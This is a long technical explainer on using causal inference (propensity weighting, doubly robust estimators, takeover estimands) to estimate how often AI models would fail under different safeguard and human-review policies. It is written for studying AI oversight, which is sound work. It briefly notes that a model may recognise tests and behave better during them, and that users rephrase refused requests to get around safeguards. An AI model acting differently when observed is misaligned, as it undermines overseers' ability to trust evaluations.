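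Only information from before the safeguard acted belongs in $X$, because adding later variables can introduce bias. For example, whether a user complained depends on both the safeguard and the failure, so comparing only requests with complaints could create a difference between the groups that wasn't there before.

### From the log to the failure rate

The failure rate with every request under setting $a$ is $E[Y(a)]$, which nobody observes directly. The assumptions turn it into something that a developer can calculate:

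$$
\begin{aligned}
E[Y(a)] &= E\big[\,E[Y(a)\mid X]\,\big] \\
&= E\big[\,E[Y(a)\mid X, A=a]\,\big] \\
&= E\big[\,E[Y\mid X, A=a]\,\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line splits the overall average into averages for each kind of request, which is always valid. The second line restricts each average to requests that actually had setting $a$, which is valid because exchangeability makes those requests representative of their kind and positivity ensures that there are some. The third line uses consistency to replace the potential outcome with the recorded one.

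The other formula uses the *propensity* $e_a(x) = P(A=a \mid X=x)$, the probability that a request with features $x$ received setting $a$. Write $1(A=a)$ for a quantity that is 1 if the request had setting $a$ and 0 if not. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
E\left[\frac{1(A=a)\,Y}{e_a(X)}\right] &= E\left[\frac{1(A=a)\,Y(a)}{e_a(X)}\right] \\
&= E\left[\frac{E[1(A=a)\mid X]\;E[Y(a)\mid X]}{e_a(X)}\right] \\
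&= E\big[\,E[Y(a)\mid X]\,\big] = E[Y(a)].
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line follows from consistency. The second follows from exchangeability, which lets us write the average of the product as a product of averages. The term $E[1(A=a)\mid X]$ is the propensity, so it cancels the denominator. Positivity ensures that the denominator is never zero.

In the invented pilot, 90% of routine requests and 20% of risky ones went without review. The first formula is the earlier calculation, which gave a failure rate of 2.8% without review. The second weights each unreviewed failure by one over its propensity, so each unreviewed risky request stands for five risky requests. This gives $720/0.9 + 400/0.2 = 2{,}800$ failures per 100,000 requests, which is the same rate.

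Boyer and colleagues extend both formulas to policies that are partly random. If the new policy reviews a share $\pi(x)$ of requests of kind $x$, each reviewed record gets the weight $\pi(x)/e_1(x)$ and each unreviewed one gets $(1-\pi(x))/e_0(x)$. Positivity then becomes easier to satisfy because, as *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* explains for medical treatments, the source data must cover only the settings the new policy could assign. For example, a company that will review every risky request doesn't need data on how risky requests turn out without review.

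### When one label covers several safeguards

Consistency often fails because a single value of $A$ can cover several different things. In their textbook *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2024) imagine two randomised trials of the same operation in identical populations. In one, experienced surgeons operate on the high-risk patients, and almost nobody dies. In the other, patients get surgeons regardless of risk, and many high-risk patients die. Both trials follow the written protocol, which doesn't say how to match patients with surgeons. Similarly, if an AI company's best reviewers handled the risky requests in the pilot, the 2% failure rate for reviewed risky requests won't hold after the company hires beginners to review everything.

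Versions of a safeguard can accumulate quickly. For example, Anthropic switched Fable 5's biology fallback from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, so a log that records only "fallback: yes" doesn't show which model was used. Whether users can see a safeguard can also matter, because someone who sees that it was triggered may rephrase the question, while someone who doesn't may mistake a weak answer for the model's best. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had decided to make Fable 5's safeguards on frontier language model development visible to users.

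Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a new classifier that flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. This changes which requests go to the fallback model, but not how that model responds to them. An analyst can account for the change by recording which classifier was running and including that in $X$. If the fallback model changes, the analyst has to give the new model a separate value of $A$ or argue that the two models would fail equally often on the same requests.

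The definition of $A$ can also determine whether the log is usable. Anthropic runs its classifiers on every request to Fable 5 and 5.1. If $A=1$ means that a classifier checked the request, no record has $A=0$, but if $A=1$ means that another model answered, there are many records of both kinds. Hernán and Robins recommend describing the randomised experiment one would ideally run, including who would be eligible, exactly what each group would get and how long the follow-up would last. To do this for a safeguard, the developer must specify the fallback model, the reviewer's training and what the user sees.

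The model's behaviour can also violate consistency. If the model recognises a test and behaves better during it, the failures recorded without a safeguard will differ from those it would produce without that safeguard in deployment. This is a reason to prefer logs of real traffic to conventional test suites, which GPT-5.2 recognised easily.

Users' reactions are harder to deal with because the notation $Y(a)$ assumes that a request's outcome depends only on the safeguard applied to that request. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) considers this reasonable for a home page that shows each user one recommendation, but not necessarily for social platforms, where users affect one another. When a chatbot user rephrases a refused request, the safeguard on the first request affects the second. Treating a whole conversation or account as the unit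 removes some of this problem, but people also tell each other what works. Attackers adapt deliberately, so a failure rate measured before they adjust to a new safeguard may underestimate the rate afterwards.

### One filter and one reviewer

Exchangeability is much easier to justify when safeguards are automated. Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, point out that an algorithm's decision depends only on its inputs and perhaps a random number, so among cases with the same inputs, it can't depend on anything else that affects the outcome. Their example is US relief money for hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, where a government formula determined eligibility. An ordinary regression suggested that each extra $1 million let a hospital take 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. When they used the formula to correct for which hospitals got money, the estimated effect was around zero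 or negative.

The same argument applies to a filter if the log holds everything the filter used. If the filter used the whole conversation and the account's history, but the log has only a topic label, exchangeability may fail. Frauen and colleagues call it an open question whether the prompt and logged context are enough for routers that choose between models. A company that built its own router can settle much of this by logging all the router's inputs.

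Many filters apply a fixed cutoff, which violates positivity. Suppose a filter scores 100,000 requests and sends the 5,000 highest-scoring ones to a weaker model. The main model answers the other 95,000 and fails on 95 of them. With the filter off, it would fail on between 95 and 5,095 requests, and the log can't narrow that range. A longer log wouldn't help, because it still wouldn't contain any high-scoring requests answered by the main model. Fable 5 launched with this kind of rule. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* describes a fallback to Opus 4.8 "on every topic related to biology and cybersecurity". A rule that strict would leave no records of Fable 5 answering such questions in ordinary use.

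Suppose the filter is replaced by a human reviewer, who sees the same scores and reviews 4,000 of the 5,000 high-scoring requests. The other 1,000 go out without review, and 38 of them (3.8%) fail. Positivity holds because some high-scoring requests are reviewed and some are not. An analyst who adjusts for the score would apply the 3.8% rate to all 5,000 and expect 190 of them to fail without review, for a total of 285 failures across all requests.

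But the reviewer also looked at whether the account had earlier warnings, on a screen that the log doesn't capture.

| High-scoring requests | All | Unchecked | Failure rate if unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account with warnings | 2,000 | 100 | 20% |
| Account without warnings | 3,000 | 900 | 2% |

Without review, the 5,000 requests would have $400 + 60 = 460$ failures, a rate of 9.2%. The total would be 555, nearly twice the analyst's estimate. This error is more dangerous than the filter's because the log contains no sign of it, whereas anyone who looks for unfiltered high-scoring requests will see that there are none. The reviewer's log gives a rate of 3.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.6% to 5.0%, far below the true rate.

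Medical researchers face the same difficulty with doctors' treatment choices. Hernán and Robins describe doctors who, unknown to the researchers, prefer to give heart transplants to nonsmokers. Recording smoking would fix that problem, but the doctors might also be reacting to something else that nobody recorded.

If the company starts recording account warnings, the analyst can get the right answer on average, but the estimate for accounts with warnings depends on just 100 unchecked requests. As the company records more of the reviewer's reasons, the reviewer's choices become more predictable and some propensities get closer to zero or one. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues describe this tension in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (2017). They consider a stricter form of positivity, in which every propensity lies between some small number $\eta$ and $1-\eta$.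 They prove that under this condition no program can predict from the features who got the treatment with an accuracy above $1-\eta$. So if a program can predict the reviewer's choices with 99% accuracy, some requests had at most a 1% chance of one of the two settings. If such a request appears under its unlikely setting, the second formula counts it at least 100 times. This is a serious problem for AI systems because $X$ may be a whole conversation, with thousands of features that could reveal the reviewer's choice.

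The analyst doesn't have to adjust for every input, though. Transplant doctors match donors and patients by certain genes, and Hernán and Robins note that researchers can ignore those genes if they don't otherwise affect survival. Positivity is then unnecessary for those genes too. An analyst might be able to use a filter's quirks in the same way. If a filter reacts to a word that has nothing to do with danger, some harmless and some dangerous requests will trip it because they contain the word, while similar requests without it will get through. The analyst could leave the word out of $X$ and compare these requests. But the analyst then has to assume that the word is irrelevant to failure, and so loses the guarantee that came with knowing all of the filter's inputs.

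A more reliable solution is to add some randomness to the filter's decisions. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) simulates a decision rule with a single cutoff score and reverses the rule's decision with probability 0.1. Exchangeability still holds because the chance of each decision depends only on known inputs, and positivity now holds too. With a real safeguard, this would mean letting some flagged requests through, which may be unacceptable for the most dangerous ones.

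Even when positivity holds, the log may contain little useful information. Douglas and colleagues simulated a choice among 10,000 items to recommend, in which the policy they wanted to evaluate picked only from the best 10. Choosing items uniformly at random satisfies positivity, but it needed 100,000 observations to match the accuracy that a policy concentrating on items with high estimated rewards reached with 1,000. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation* (2026) similarly finds that the important factor is how much the choices of the policy that collected the data differ from those of the policy under evaluation, not how random the first policy was. By analogy, a log from one filter is likely to be much better for evaluating a slightly different cutoff than for estimating what happens with no filter, provided there was some randomness near the cutoff.

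### Information that is missing when the system runs

The features an analyst needs for adjustment may not be available to the system when it has to act. In *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (2021), Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova call this *runtime confounding*. Their example is a child welfare hotline, where workers decide which reports to investigate. The workers hear the call and can also see a risk score based on administrative records. The call affects their decision and is recorded, but the scoring program can't use it, partly because the agency's software can't analyse speech in real time.

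Write $V$ for the features available when the system runs and $Z$ for the ones available only afterwards. Exchangeability holds given both but fails given $V$ alone. It is common practice to drop $Z$ and train a model on the cases that had the setting of interest. If workers acted on the riskiest cases, the cases they left alone were safer than average, so a model trained on them will underestimate the risk of doing nothing. The correct prediction is

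$$E[Y(a)\mid V] = E\big[\,E[Y \mid V, Z, A=a]\,\big|\,V\,\big].$$

The developer first estimates failure from all the features, then averages over the values of $Z$ that occur with each $V$. In the reviewer example, $V$ is the score and $Z$ is whether the account has warnings. Dropping $Z$ gives a risk of 3.8% for an unchecked high-scoring request. Averaging over $Z$ gives $0.4 \times 20\% + 0.6 \times 2\% = 9.2\%$. A company that used the 3.8% figure to decide which requests a new filter should stop would let too many through, even if it had the information to calculate the 9.2% figure.

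Coston and colleagues tried this on more than 30,000 calls to a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, treating race and the allegations in the call as $Z$. The common practice had an average squared error of 0.290, compared with 0.249 for the two-step method and 0.248 for a version that also models the workers' decisions. These figures depend on the assumption that the recorded features capture everything relevant to the workers' choices.

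The problem is easier to avoid for a single overall failure rate. The developer calculates that rate afterward from the complete log, so it doesn't matter that the running system had no access to $Z$.

### What the data can check

Hernán and Robins call it "logically impossible" to verify exchangeability from the data. Verifying it would require comparing the potential outcome $Y(a)$ between requests that had setting $a$ and similar requests that didn't, but the log has no $Y(a)$ for the second group. Recording more features makes the assumption more plausible but can't prove it.

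AI developers can partly solve this problem with replay if the failure is visible in the answer. They compare how often answers to reviewed requests failed before review with how often answers to unreviewed requests with the same recorded features failed. In the example, the rates would be about 10.6% for the checked high-scoring requests and 3.8% for the unchecked ones, so the analyst would know that the log was missing something. Similar rates would be less conclusive, because the reviewer might also react to signs of harm that appear only after the answer.

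Developers can partly check consistency only if the log records which model, reviewer and classifier version handled each request. They can then compare failure rates between versions for similar requests. Even so, no log can show how users will react to a safeguard they haven't encountered.

Positivity is the easiest assumption to check, by counting how many requests of each kind appear under each setting. With many features, some combinations will be empty by chance, so it also helps to look at the safeguard's rule. The weighting formula still produces a number when positivity fails, so skipping this check can lead to a wrong estimate. If reviewers in the original pilot had checked every risky request, the formula would count only the routine failures and give 0.8% as the rate without review, when the true rate is 2.8%. By coincidence, 0.8% is also the failure rate with review everywhere,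 so review would again look useless.

Researchers often skip the positivity assumption. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* reviewed 79 medical studies and found that 54 didn't mention it. Only seven mentioned or checked all three assumptions.

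## How do the estimators work, and how well do they perform?

If the three assumptions hold, an analyst can estimate the failure rate by fitting statistical models to the log. Counting is enough in the invented pilot, because it has only two kinds of requests and thousands of records of each. In a real log, $X$ may include the text of the request, the account's history and a filter's score, so hardly any two requests are alike. A model lets the analyst use information from similar requests.

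The analyst can fit an outcome model $\hat r_a(x)$, which predicts how often requests with features $x$ fail under safeguard setting $a$. The analyst can also fit a propensity model $\hat e_a(x)$, which predicts how often such requests get that setting. The hats mark estimates.

### Three formulas

One estimator uses only the outcome model. To estimate the failure rate without review, the analyst fits the model to the unreviewed requests, predicts the risk of all $n$ requests and averages the predictions:

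$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \hat r_a(X_i).$$

In the pilot, this is the calculation that gave 2,800 failures, or 2.8%.

Inverse probability weighting is the name for the earlier weighting formula, which uses only the propensity model:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{1(A_i=a)}{\hat e_a(X_i)}\,Y_i.$$

It also gives 2.8% for the pilot.

The doubly robust estimator uses both models. It starts from the outcome model's predictions, checks them against the requests whose outcome under setting $a$ is known, and adds the weighted errors back in:

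$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left[\hat r_a(X_i) + \frac{1(A_i=a)}{\hat e_a(X_i)}\big(Y_i - \hat r_a(X_i)\big)\right].$$

With correct models, the errors in the pilot add up to zero for each kind of request, so the answer is again 2.8%. The estimators differ when a model is wrong. Suppose the outcome model does not use the request type and predicts the overall unreviewed rate, $1{,}120/76{,}000 \approx 1.47\%$, for every request. Its predictions add up to only 1,474 failures. Among the unreviewed requests, it predicts 1,061 routine failures when there were 720, and 59 risky failures when there were 400, so it is 341 too high on routine requests and 341 too low on risky ones. Dividing these errors by the propensities, 0.9 and 0.2, gives 379 and 1,705. The corrected total is $1{,}474 - 379 + 1{,}705 = 2{,}800$ failures.

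Now suppose the outcome model is right, but the analyst sets the propensity for every request to 0.76, the overall share without review. The outcome model's errors still add up to zero within each request type, so dividing them by the wrong propensity still gives zero. If both models ignore the request type, the errors of +341 and −341 get the same weight and cancel, which leaves the raw rate of 1.47%.

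| Models | Outcome model alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2.80% | 2.80% | 2.80% |
| Outcome model ignores request type | 1.47% | 2.80% | 2.80% |
| Propensity set to 0.76 for every request | 2.80% | 1.47% | 2.80% |
| Both wrong | 1.47% | 1.47% | 1.47% |

An analyst can catch a propensity mistake like this one by checking whether the weighted requests resemble the whole log. Risky requests make up 20% of the pilot's traffic. With the correct weights, they also make up 20% of the weighted unreviewed group, but with a constant weight they make up about 5%.

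The safeguard determines which model is easier to get right. If a company has built a known random element into a filter, it can calculate the propensities instead of estimating them, and weighting works no matter how odd the pattern of failures is. Human reviewers' choices are harder to model, so the outcome model matters more.

Neither model can correct for a feature missing from the log. In the earlier example, the reviewer looked at account warnings that the log didn't capture. Even if an analyst fit both models perfectly to the recorded scores, all three estimators would still give about half the true number of failures. The term "doubly robust" covers mistakes in fitting the models, not false assumptions about the log.

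### Why two mediocre models can be enough

In practice, both models will be somewhat wrong. Apart from chance, the doubly robust estimate differs from the true rate by

$$E\left[\left(\frac{e_a(X)}{\hat e_a(X)} - 1\right)\big(r_a(X) - \hat r_a(X)\big)\right].$$

The first factor is the relative error in the weights, and the second is the error in the predicted failure rate. The expression is zero if either factor is zero everywhere, and if both are small, their product is much smaller. Suppose the analyst estimates the propensity of risky requests as 0.22 instead of 0.20, and their failure rate without review as 9% instead of 10%, but has the correct figures for routine requests. Weighting alone gives 2.62%, and the outcome model alone gives 2.60%. The doubly robust estimate is 2.78%, and its error is about a tenth of the error in either of the other estimates.

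This multiplication makes machine-learned models usable here. Halving the random error of an ordinary average takes four times as much data. Flexible models usually learn more slowly because they don't assume a simple formula, and one might need sixteen times as much data to halve its error. If such a model is used alone, its error shrinks more slowly than the random error, so a standard confidence interval eventually becomes too narrow to cover the truth. In the doubly robust estimator, sixteen times as much data halves both models' errors and so quarters their product, which shrinks as fast as the random error. In their work on runtime confounding, Coston and colleagues state this condition as errors that shrink at the rate $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the sample size.

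Their result also requires the analyst to split the data. A flexible model can memorise the records it was fitted to. If it has memorised the outcome of every unreviewed request, then $Y_i - \hat r_a(X_i)$ is zero for all of them, and the formula no longer corrects the model's errors on other requests. The analyst can avoid this by fitting the models on one half of the log and applying the formula to the other half. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results, which is called cross-fitting, makes use of all the data.

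### How precise the estimate is

The doubly robust estimate is the average of $\phi_i$, the expression in square brackets in the doubly robust formula, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly that average plus or minus $1.96\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(\phi)/n}$. Individual values of $\phi_i$ can fall below 0 or above 1, so they aren't probabilities. In the pilot, an unreviewed risky request has $\phi_i = 4.6$ if it failed and $-0.4$ if it didn't, while a reviewed risky request has $\phi_i = 0.1$ either way.

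For the pilot, the interval runs from about 2.6% to 3.0%. This is more than twice as wide as the interval around the raw rate of 1.47%, but it contains the correct rate. About nine tenths of the variance comes from the 4,000 risky requests that nobody reviewed, because each of them counts as five in the estimate. Leaving another thousand risky requests unreviewed would narrow the interval far more than logging another thousand routine ones, but it would also lead to more failures.

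A smaller policy change is easier to forecast. Under the earlier plan to review every risky request and 4,000 routine ones, the weights are $1/0.8 = 1.25$ for each reviewed risky request, $0.05/0.1 = 0.5$ for each reviewed routine one, and $0.95/0.9 \approx 1.06$ for each unreviewed routine one. The total is $320 \times 1.25 + 40 \times 0.5 + 720 \times 0.95/0.9 = 1{,}180$ failures, as before. No weight exceeds 1.25, so the interval is much narrower, from about 1.11% to 1.25%.

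### Testing a risk predictor

Companies also build models that predict which requests will fail, for example to decide which requests to review. Testing such a predictor on the log has the same problem as estimating the failure rate. If a reviewer stopped a dangerous answer, the log records no failure, so a predictor that rated the request as dangerous appears wrong.

The same three formulas solve this. Let $s_i$ be the predicted risk of request $i$. The analyst replaces the failure $Y_i$ with a measure of prediction error, such as $(Y_i - s_i)^2$, and replaces the outcome model with a *conditional loss model* $\hat h_a(x)$, which predicts that error from the request's features. When the outcome is 0 or 1, the average squared error is called the Brier score, and no new model is necessary. Since $Y^2 = Y$, expanding the square gives

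$$h_a(x) = r_a(x)(1 - 2s) + s^2,$$

so an analyst who can predict failures can also calculate the expected error.

The formulas can measure a predictor's error even when the predictor is poor, because they treat its predictions as a fixed list of numbers and compare them with the outcomes. The predictor can also use fewer features than the analyst needs to correct for confounding. Only the models used for that correction have to be right, and the doubly robust version needs only one of them to be right.

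The correction matters in an example from the pilot, where one team trains a risk score on all the records and another trains its score to predict failure without review.

| | Score trained on all records | Score for failure without review |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk, routine requests | 0.95% | 1% |
| Predicted risk, risky requests | 3.6% | 10% |
| Squared error in the log | 0.0145 | 0.0153 |
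| Squared error if nobody reviewed | 0.0267 | 0.0259 |

The score trained on all records performs better on the log because it correctly predicts what happens when reviewers check most of the risky requests. But if the company used that score to decide whether it could do without reviewers, it would underestimate the danger of risky requests by a factor of almost three.

Other measures of a predictor need slightly different arithmetic. Calibration means that among requests with a predicted risk of 10%, for example, about 10% fail. To check calibration for a world without review, the analyst averages $\phi_i$ over the requests with predictions near 10%. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen non-failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC compares pairs of requests,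 its weighting version weights each pair by the product of the two requests' weights.

### Simulations in which the worse predictor looks better

Researchers can check these corrections in simulations, where they can generate both potential outcomes. Boyer and colleagues simulated a treatment that lowers a numerical outcome by 3 points. About half of the 1,000 people in each run got the treatment, with a probability that depended on the variable that drove the outcome. The aim was to predict what everyone's outcome would be without treatment. One predictor ignored treatment, and the other used weights to correct for it. The researchers fitted both on half of the data, tested them on the other half and repeated this 10,000 times.

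Measured against the recorded outcomes, the predictor that ignored treatment had an average squared error of 2.9, and the corrected one had 5.5. Their true errors for a world without treatment were 3.6 and 1.0, and the inverse probability weighted estimates matched these values. The corrected predictor did worse against the recorded outcomes because its predictions were about 3 points too high for the half of the sample that got the treatment. This adds $3^2 = 9$ to the squared error for that half, or 4.5 overall, which raises the average from 1.0 to 5.5.

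The same reversal happened when both predictors omitted a necessary squared term. Measured against the recorded outcomes, the predictor that ignored treatment had an error of 16.8 and the other had an error of 19.5, but their true errors were 17.5 and 15.0. Weighting again recovered the true values, even though both predictors were poor.

van Egeraat, Keogh and van Geloven, in *ipeval*, describe free software for these checks, based on the methods of Keogh and van Geloven (2024), in *Prediction Under Interventions*. Their worked example uses 10,000 simulated patients to test two predictors of a bad outcome, again one that ignores confounding and one that corrects for it. Treatment lowers the risk, but sicker patients get it more often. The predictor that ignores confounding therefore gives a higher risk with treatment than without it, and a doctor who relied on it would treat nobody. It is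 the mistake of the manager in the pilot who wanted to drop review.

On the recorded outcomes, this harmful predictor scores better than the corrected one on both measures, with a Brier score of 0.197 against 0.208 and an AUC of 0.764 against 0.739. After weighting to represent a population without treatment, the corrected predictor has the better Brier score, 0.194 against 0.208. In that population, the number of bad outcomes is 1.25 times the harmful predictor's forecast and 1.01 times the corrected one's. In a population where everyone is treated, the ratios are 0.81 and 0.97.

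The weighted AUCs, however, are identical for the two predictors. Once everyone has the same treatment, both predictors rank patients in the same order, by the one remaining feature, and AUC depends only on order. A developer who wants to know how many failures to expect shouldn't choose a predictor by AUC alone, because a predictor can rank every request correctly and still be wrong about how many will fail.

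### What happens when the models are wrong

Boyer and colleagues designed a second simulation to test the estimators themselves. The outcome was now yes or no, 55% of people got the treatment, and the probabilities of both treatment and outcome depended on the square of one feature. To make a model wrong, they left out the squared term. They then estimated the Brier score and AUC that a simple predictor would have if nobody got the treatment. Each cell gives the bias as a percentage of the true value, first for the Brier score and then for the AUC.

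| What was wrong | Conditional loss | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 / −0.2 | 0.2 / −0.3 | 0.0 / −0.1 |
| Propensity model | 0.2 / −0.2 | 4.7 / −2.8 | 0.2 / −0.3 |
| Conditional loss model | 2.9 / −0.9 | 0.2 / −0.3 | 0.0 / −0.1 |
| Nothing specified, flexible curves for both | 0.8 / −0.3 | 1.1 / −0.7 | 0.1 / −0.1 |

Using the recorded outcomes uncorrected gave biases of −2.1% and −5.4%, so for the Brier score, weighting with a wrong propensity model was worse than no correction. The doubly robust estimator still worked when one model was wrong, but Boyer and colleagues report that it too was biased when both were. The last row is the most relevant to AI logs, since nobody knows the correct formula for how reviewers choose or how models fail. For that row, the researchers let the software fit smooth curves to each feature, and the doubly robust estimator had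 almost no bias, while the other two still had some.

All of these corrections increase the random error. Weighting generally had the largest spread between runs and the conditional loss estimator had the smallest. The published biases and spreads imply that the uncorrected Brier score was typically closer to the truth in a single run than the doubly robust one, with about half the root-mean-square error. Its bias was small, and with 1,000 people the correction added more error than it removed. More data reduces the random error but not the bias, so with roughly nine times as many records the doubly robust estimate would be more accurate. For AUC, where the uncorrected bias was larger, the doubly robust estimate was more accurate even with 1,000 people. A company with a short log and mild confounding could reasonably report both the corrected and uncorrected figures. In the pilot, where the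 raw rate is about half the true one, the reduction in bias clearly outweighs the added random error.

### Heart disease without statins

Boyer and colleagues also tried the estimators on real patients, using a US heart disease study of 6,814 people from six communities. They wanted to know how well a predictor of ten-year risk would work if nobody took statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs. The analysis had 4,149 eligible participants, of whom 288 had a heart attack or stroke or died of coronary heart disease. Some people began taking statins during the follow-up, which requires separate methods to handle.

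For an ordinary predictor that ignored statin use, the squared error on recorded outcomes was 0.069. The estimated error without statins was 0.086 with the conditional loss estimator, 0.090 with the doubly robust one and 0.109 with weighting. These estimates are 25% to 58% higher than the error on recorded outcomes. Some increase would be expected even if every predicted risk were exactly right, because squared error tends to rise when a rare event becomes more common. But the predictor also generally underestimated the risk without statins, which is a fault in a tool that helps doctors decide who should start taking them.

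A second predictor, which the researchers had corrected for statin use, looked slightly worse on recorded outcomes, with an error of 0.072. But it had a lower error than the first predictor on all three corrected estimates. The evidence for this is weaker than in the simulations, because the doubly robust estimates were 0.087 for the second predictor and 0.090 for the first, and each had a standard error about twice the 0.003 difference.

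If both underlying models were right, the three estimates should differ only by chance. They range from 0.086 to 0.109, which Boyer and colleagues take as a sign that at least one model was wrong. An AI developer can run the same check by calculating all three estimates. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because in the pilot all three estimators give 1.47% even when both models ignore the request type.

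### Which child welfare calls to investigate

Testing a predictor only on the cases that got no intervention does not work as a substitute for this modelling, even though the outcomes of those cases are the ones of interest. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) show why in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, which studies tools that estimate risk to help people decide whether to intervene, as in child welfare or criminal justice.

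Suppose a risk score flags exactly the risky requests in the pilot. Without review, those requests would account for 2,000 of the 2,800 failures, so the score would catch 71% of them. In the whole log, it appears to catch only 720 of 1,480, or 49%, because reviewers prevented many of the failures it had predicted. Among unreviewed requests alone, the apparent share falls further, to 400 of 1,120, or 36%, because reviewers handled most of the risky requests. The doubly robust method of Coston and colleagues sums $\phi_i$ over the flagged requests and divides by the sum over all requests, which gives 71%. They derive similar formulas for false alarms and for the share of flagged cases that would fail.

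The first test of the method used 100,000 simulated cases, in which an intervention cut the risk of a bad outcome to a tenth of what it would otherwise have been. Without the intervention, 40% of cases would have gone badly, but only 17% did in the records. A predictor trained on recorded outcomes looked better than one trained to predict risk without intervention, but was actually worse. The doubly robust curves came closest to the true ones. The simulation was a favourable test because both fitted models had the correct form.

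The researchers then used more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny County child welfare hotline, the setting of their later work on runtime confounding. The intervention was an investigation, and the bad outcome was another report about the family within six months. Each call had more than 1,000 features, and the researchers fitted the risk and propensity models with random forests, which average many decision trees. The three tests gave different results. On recorded outcomes, the predictor trained on those outcomes seemed better. Among calls that nobody investigated, the two predictors seemed about equally good. On the doubly robust test, the predictor of risk without an investigation seemed better, and the other seemed to underestimate that risk.

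Nobody knows what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation, so the researchers checked indirectly, by seeing which predictor gave high scores to children whom social workers later placed outside the home. If the county investigated the highest-scoring half of calls, which is roughly the share it investigates now, the predictor of risk without an investigation would pick out 73% of these cases, and the predictor trained on recorded outcomes would pick out just over half. Their AUCs for predicting placement were 0.62 and 0.48 respectively, so the second predictor did slightly worse than guessing. This supports the conclusion drawn from the doubly robust estimates, provided that social workers' decisions are a fair guide to risk, but it doesn't confirm the size of any estimated error.

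The distortion can also make a sound predictor look unfair. Coston and colleagues imagine a school that tutors only boys, because the sessions clash with the girls' sports practice, and where everyone who gets a tutor passes the exam. A predictor that correctly identifies everyone who would fail without help will seem to raise more false alarms about boys. In the hotline data, the predictor of risk without an investigation looked badly calibrated by race when checked against recorded outcomes, because workers were more likely to investigate cases involving Black families, and investigation lowered the risk. In the doubly robust test, it was well calibrated for both Black and white families. Similarly, if an AI company's reviewers checked requests in one language more often than in others, an accurate risk score would seem too high for requests in that language. Lowering the scores to correct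 this would leave those requests with too little protection.

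## What if a safeguard steps in partway through a run?

The estimators so far treat a safeguard as a single decision, such as whether a reviewer checks an answer. But an AI agent may work on a task for hours, and a person can take over at any point. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that among successful agent tasks at OpenAI that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

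Medical statisticians have an equivalent problem called *treatment drop-in*, in which patients start a treatment after the moment of prediction but before the outcome. *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop-in* (Sperrin, Martin and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of QRISK3, a score for the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. Its developers used records of people who weren't taking statins at the start, but some of those people began taking them later. A patient with a predicted risk below 10% may therefore look safe only because similar patients in the records soon got the drug. If a doctor withholds statins because of the low score, the prediction no longer applies.

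By analogy, a *safeguard drop-in* is a safeguard that starts partway through an evaluated run. If reviewers take over runs that seem to be going wrong, a model trained on the logs to predict failures will underestimate how often the agent fails when nobody intervenes. Using only runs that began without a reviewer doesn't solve this, because a reviewer may have taken over later.

### Four failure rates from the same runs

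Suppose a company logs 10,000 agent runs. A warning sign, such as the agent repeating a failed command, appears in 2,000 of them. Reviewers take control of 1,500 of these runs and 400 of the other 8,000.

| Warning sign | Reviewer took over | Runs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | no | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| Yes | yes | 1,500 | 30 | 2% |
| No | no | 7,600 | 76 | 1% |
| No | yes | 400 | 2 | 0.5% |

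This agent's "failure rate" could mean several things. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) defines four estimands for patients who may start a treatment during follow-up. In the table below, $T$ is the time until failure, $V$ is the time until takeover, and $t$ is the end of the period of interest. $T^{v=\infty}$ is what the time until failure would be if no takeover ever happened.

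| Estimand | Formula | Runs counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, ignoring takeover | $P(T \le t)$ | 258 | 2.58% |
| Failure or takeover | $P(\min(T,V) \le t)$ | 2,126 | 21.26% |
| Failure before takeover | $P(T \le t,\ T < V)$ | 226 | 2.26% |
| Failure had nobody intervened | $P(T^{v=\infty} \le t)$ | 680 | 6.80% |

The 2.58% figure is the right forecast for a company that will keep the same reviewers with the same habits and wants to know how many failures its customers will see.

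The 21.26% is useful for staffing and pricing, because the other 78.74% of runs succeed without human help, but it is a poor estimate of the agent's own failure rate. If the warning sign captures everything relevant to the reviewers' choices, only 454 of the 1,900 runs they took over would have failed without them, so about three quarters of the takeovers interrupted a run that would have succeeded.

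The 2.26% figure includes only failures that nobody stepped in to prevent. It is useful for deciding whether reviewers need earlier alerts, but it is a bad target because reviewers could bring it to zero by taking over every run at the start.

A company considering letting the agent run unsupervised needs the 6.8% rate, because it is the only one of the four that doesn't depend on how often reviewers step in. If reviewers became busier and took over only 750 of the runs with a warning, the first three rates would change to 4.68%, 16.01% and 4.51%, and the last would stay at 6.8%.

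Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces one such change. On several plans, the coding agent will by default no longer ask users to approve each action. Users' habits can also change without an announcement. According to The Decoder, new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users grant more autonomy as they gain experience.

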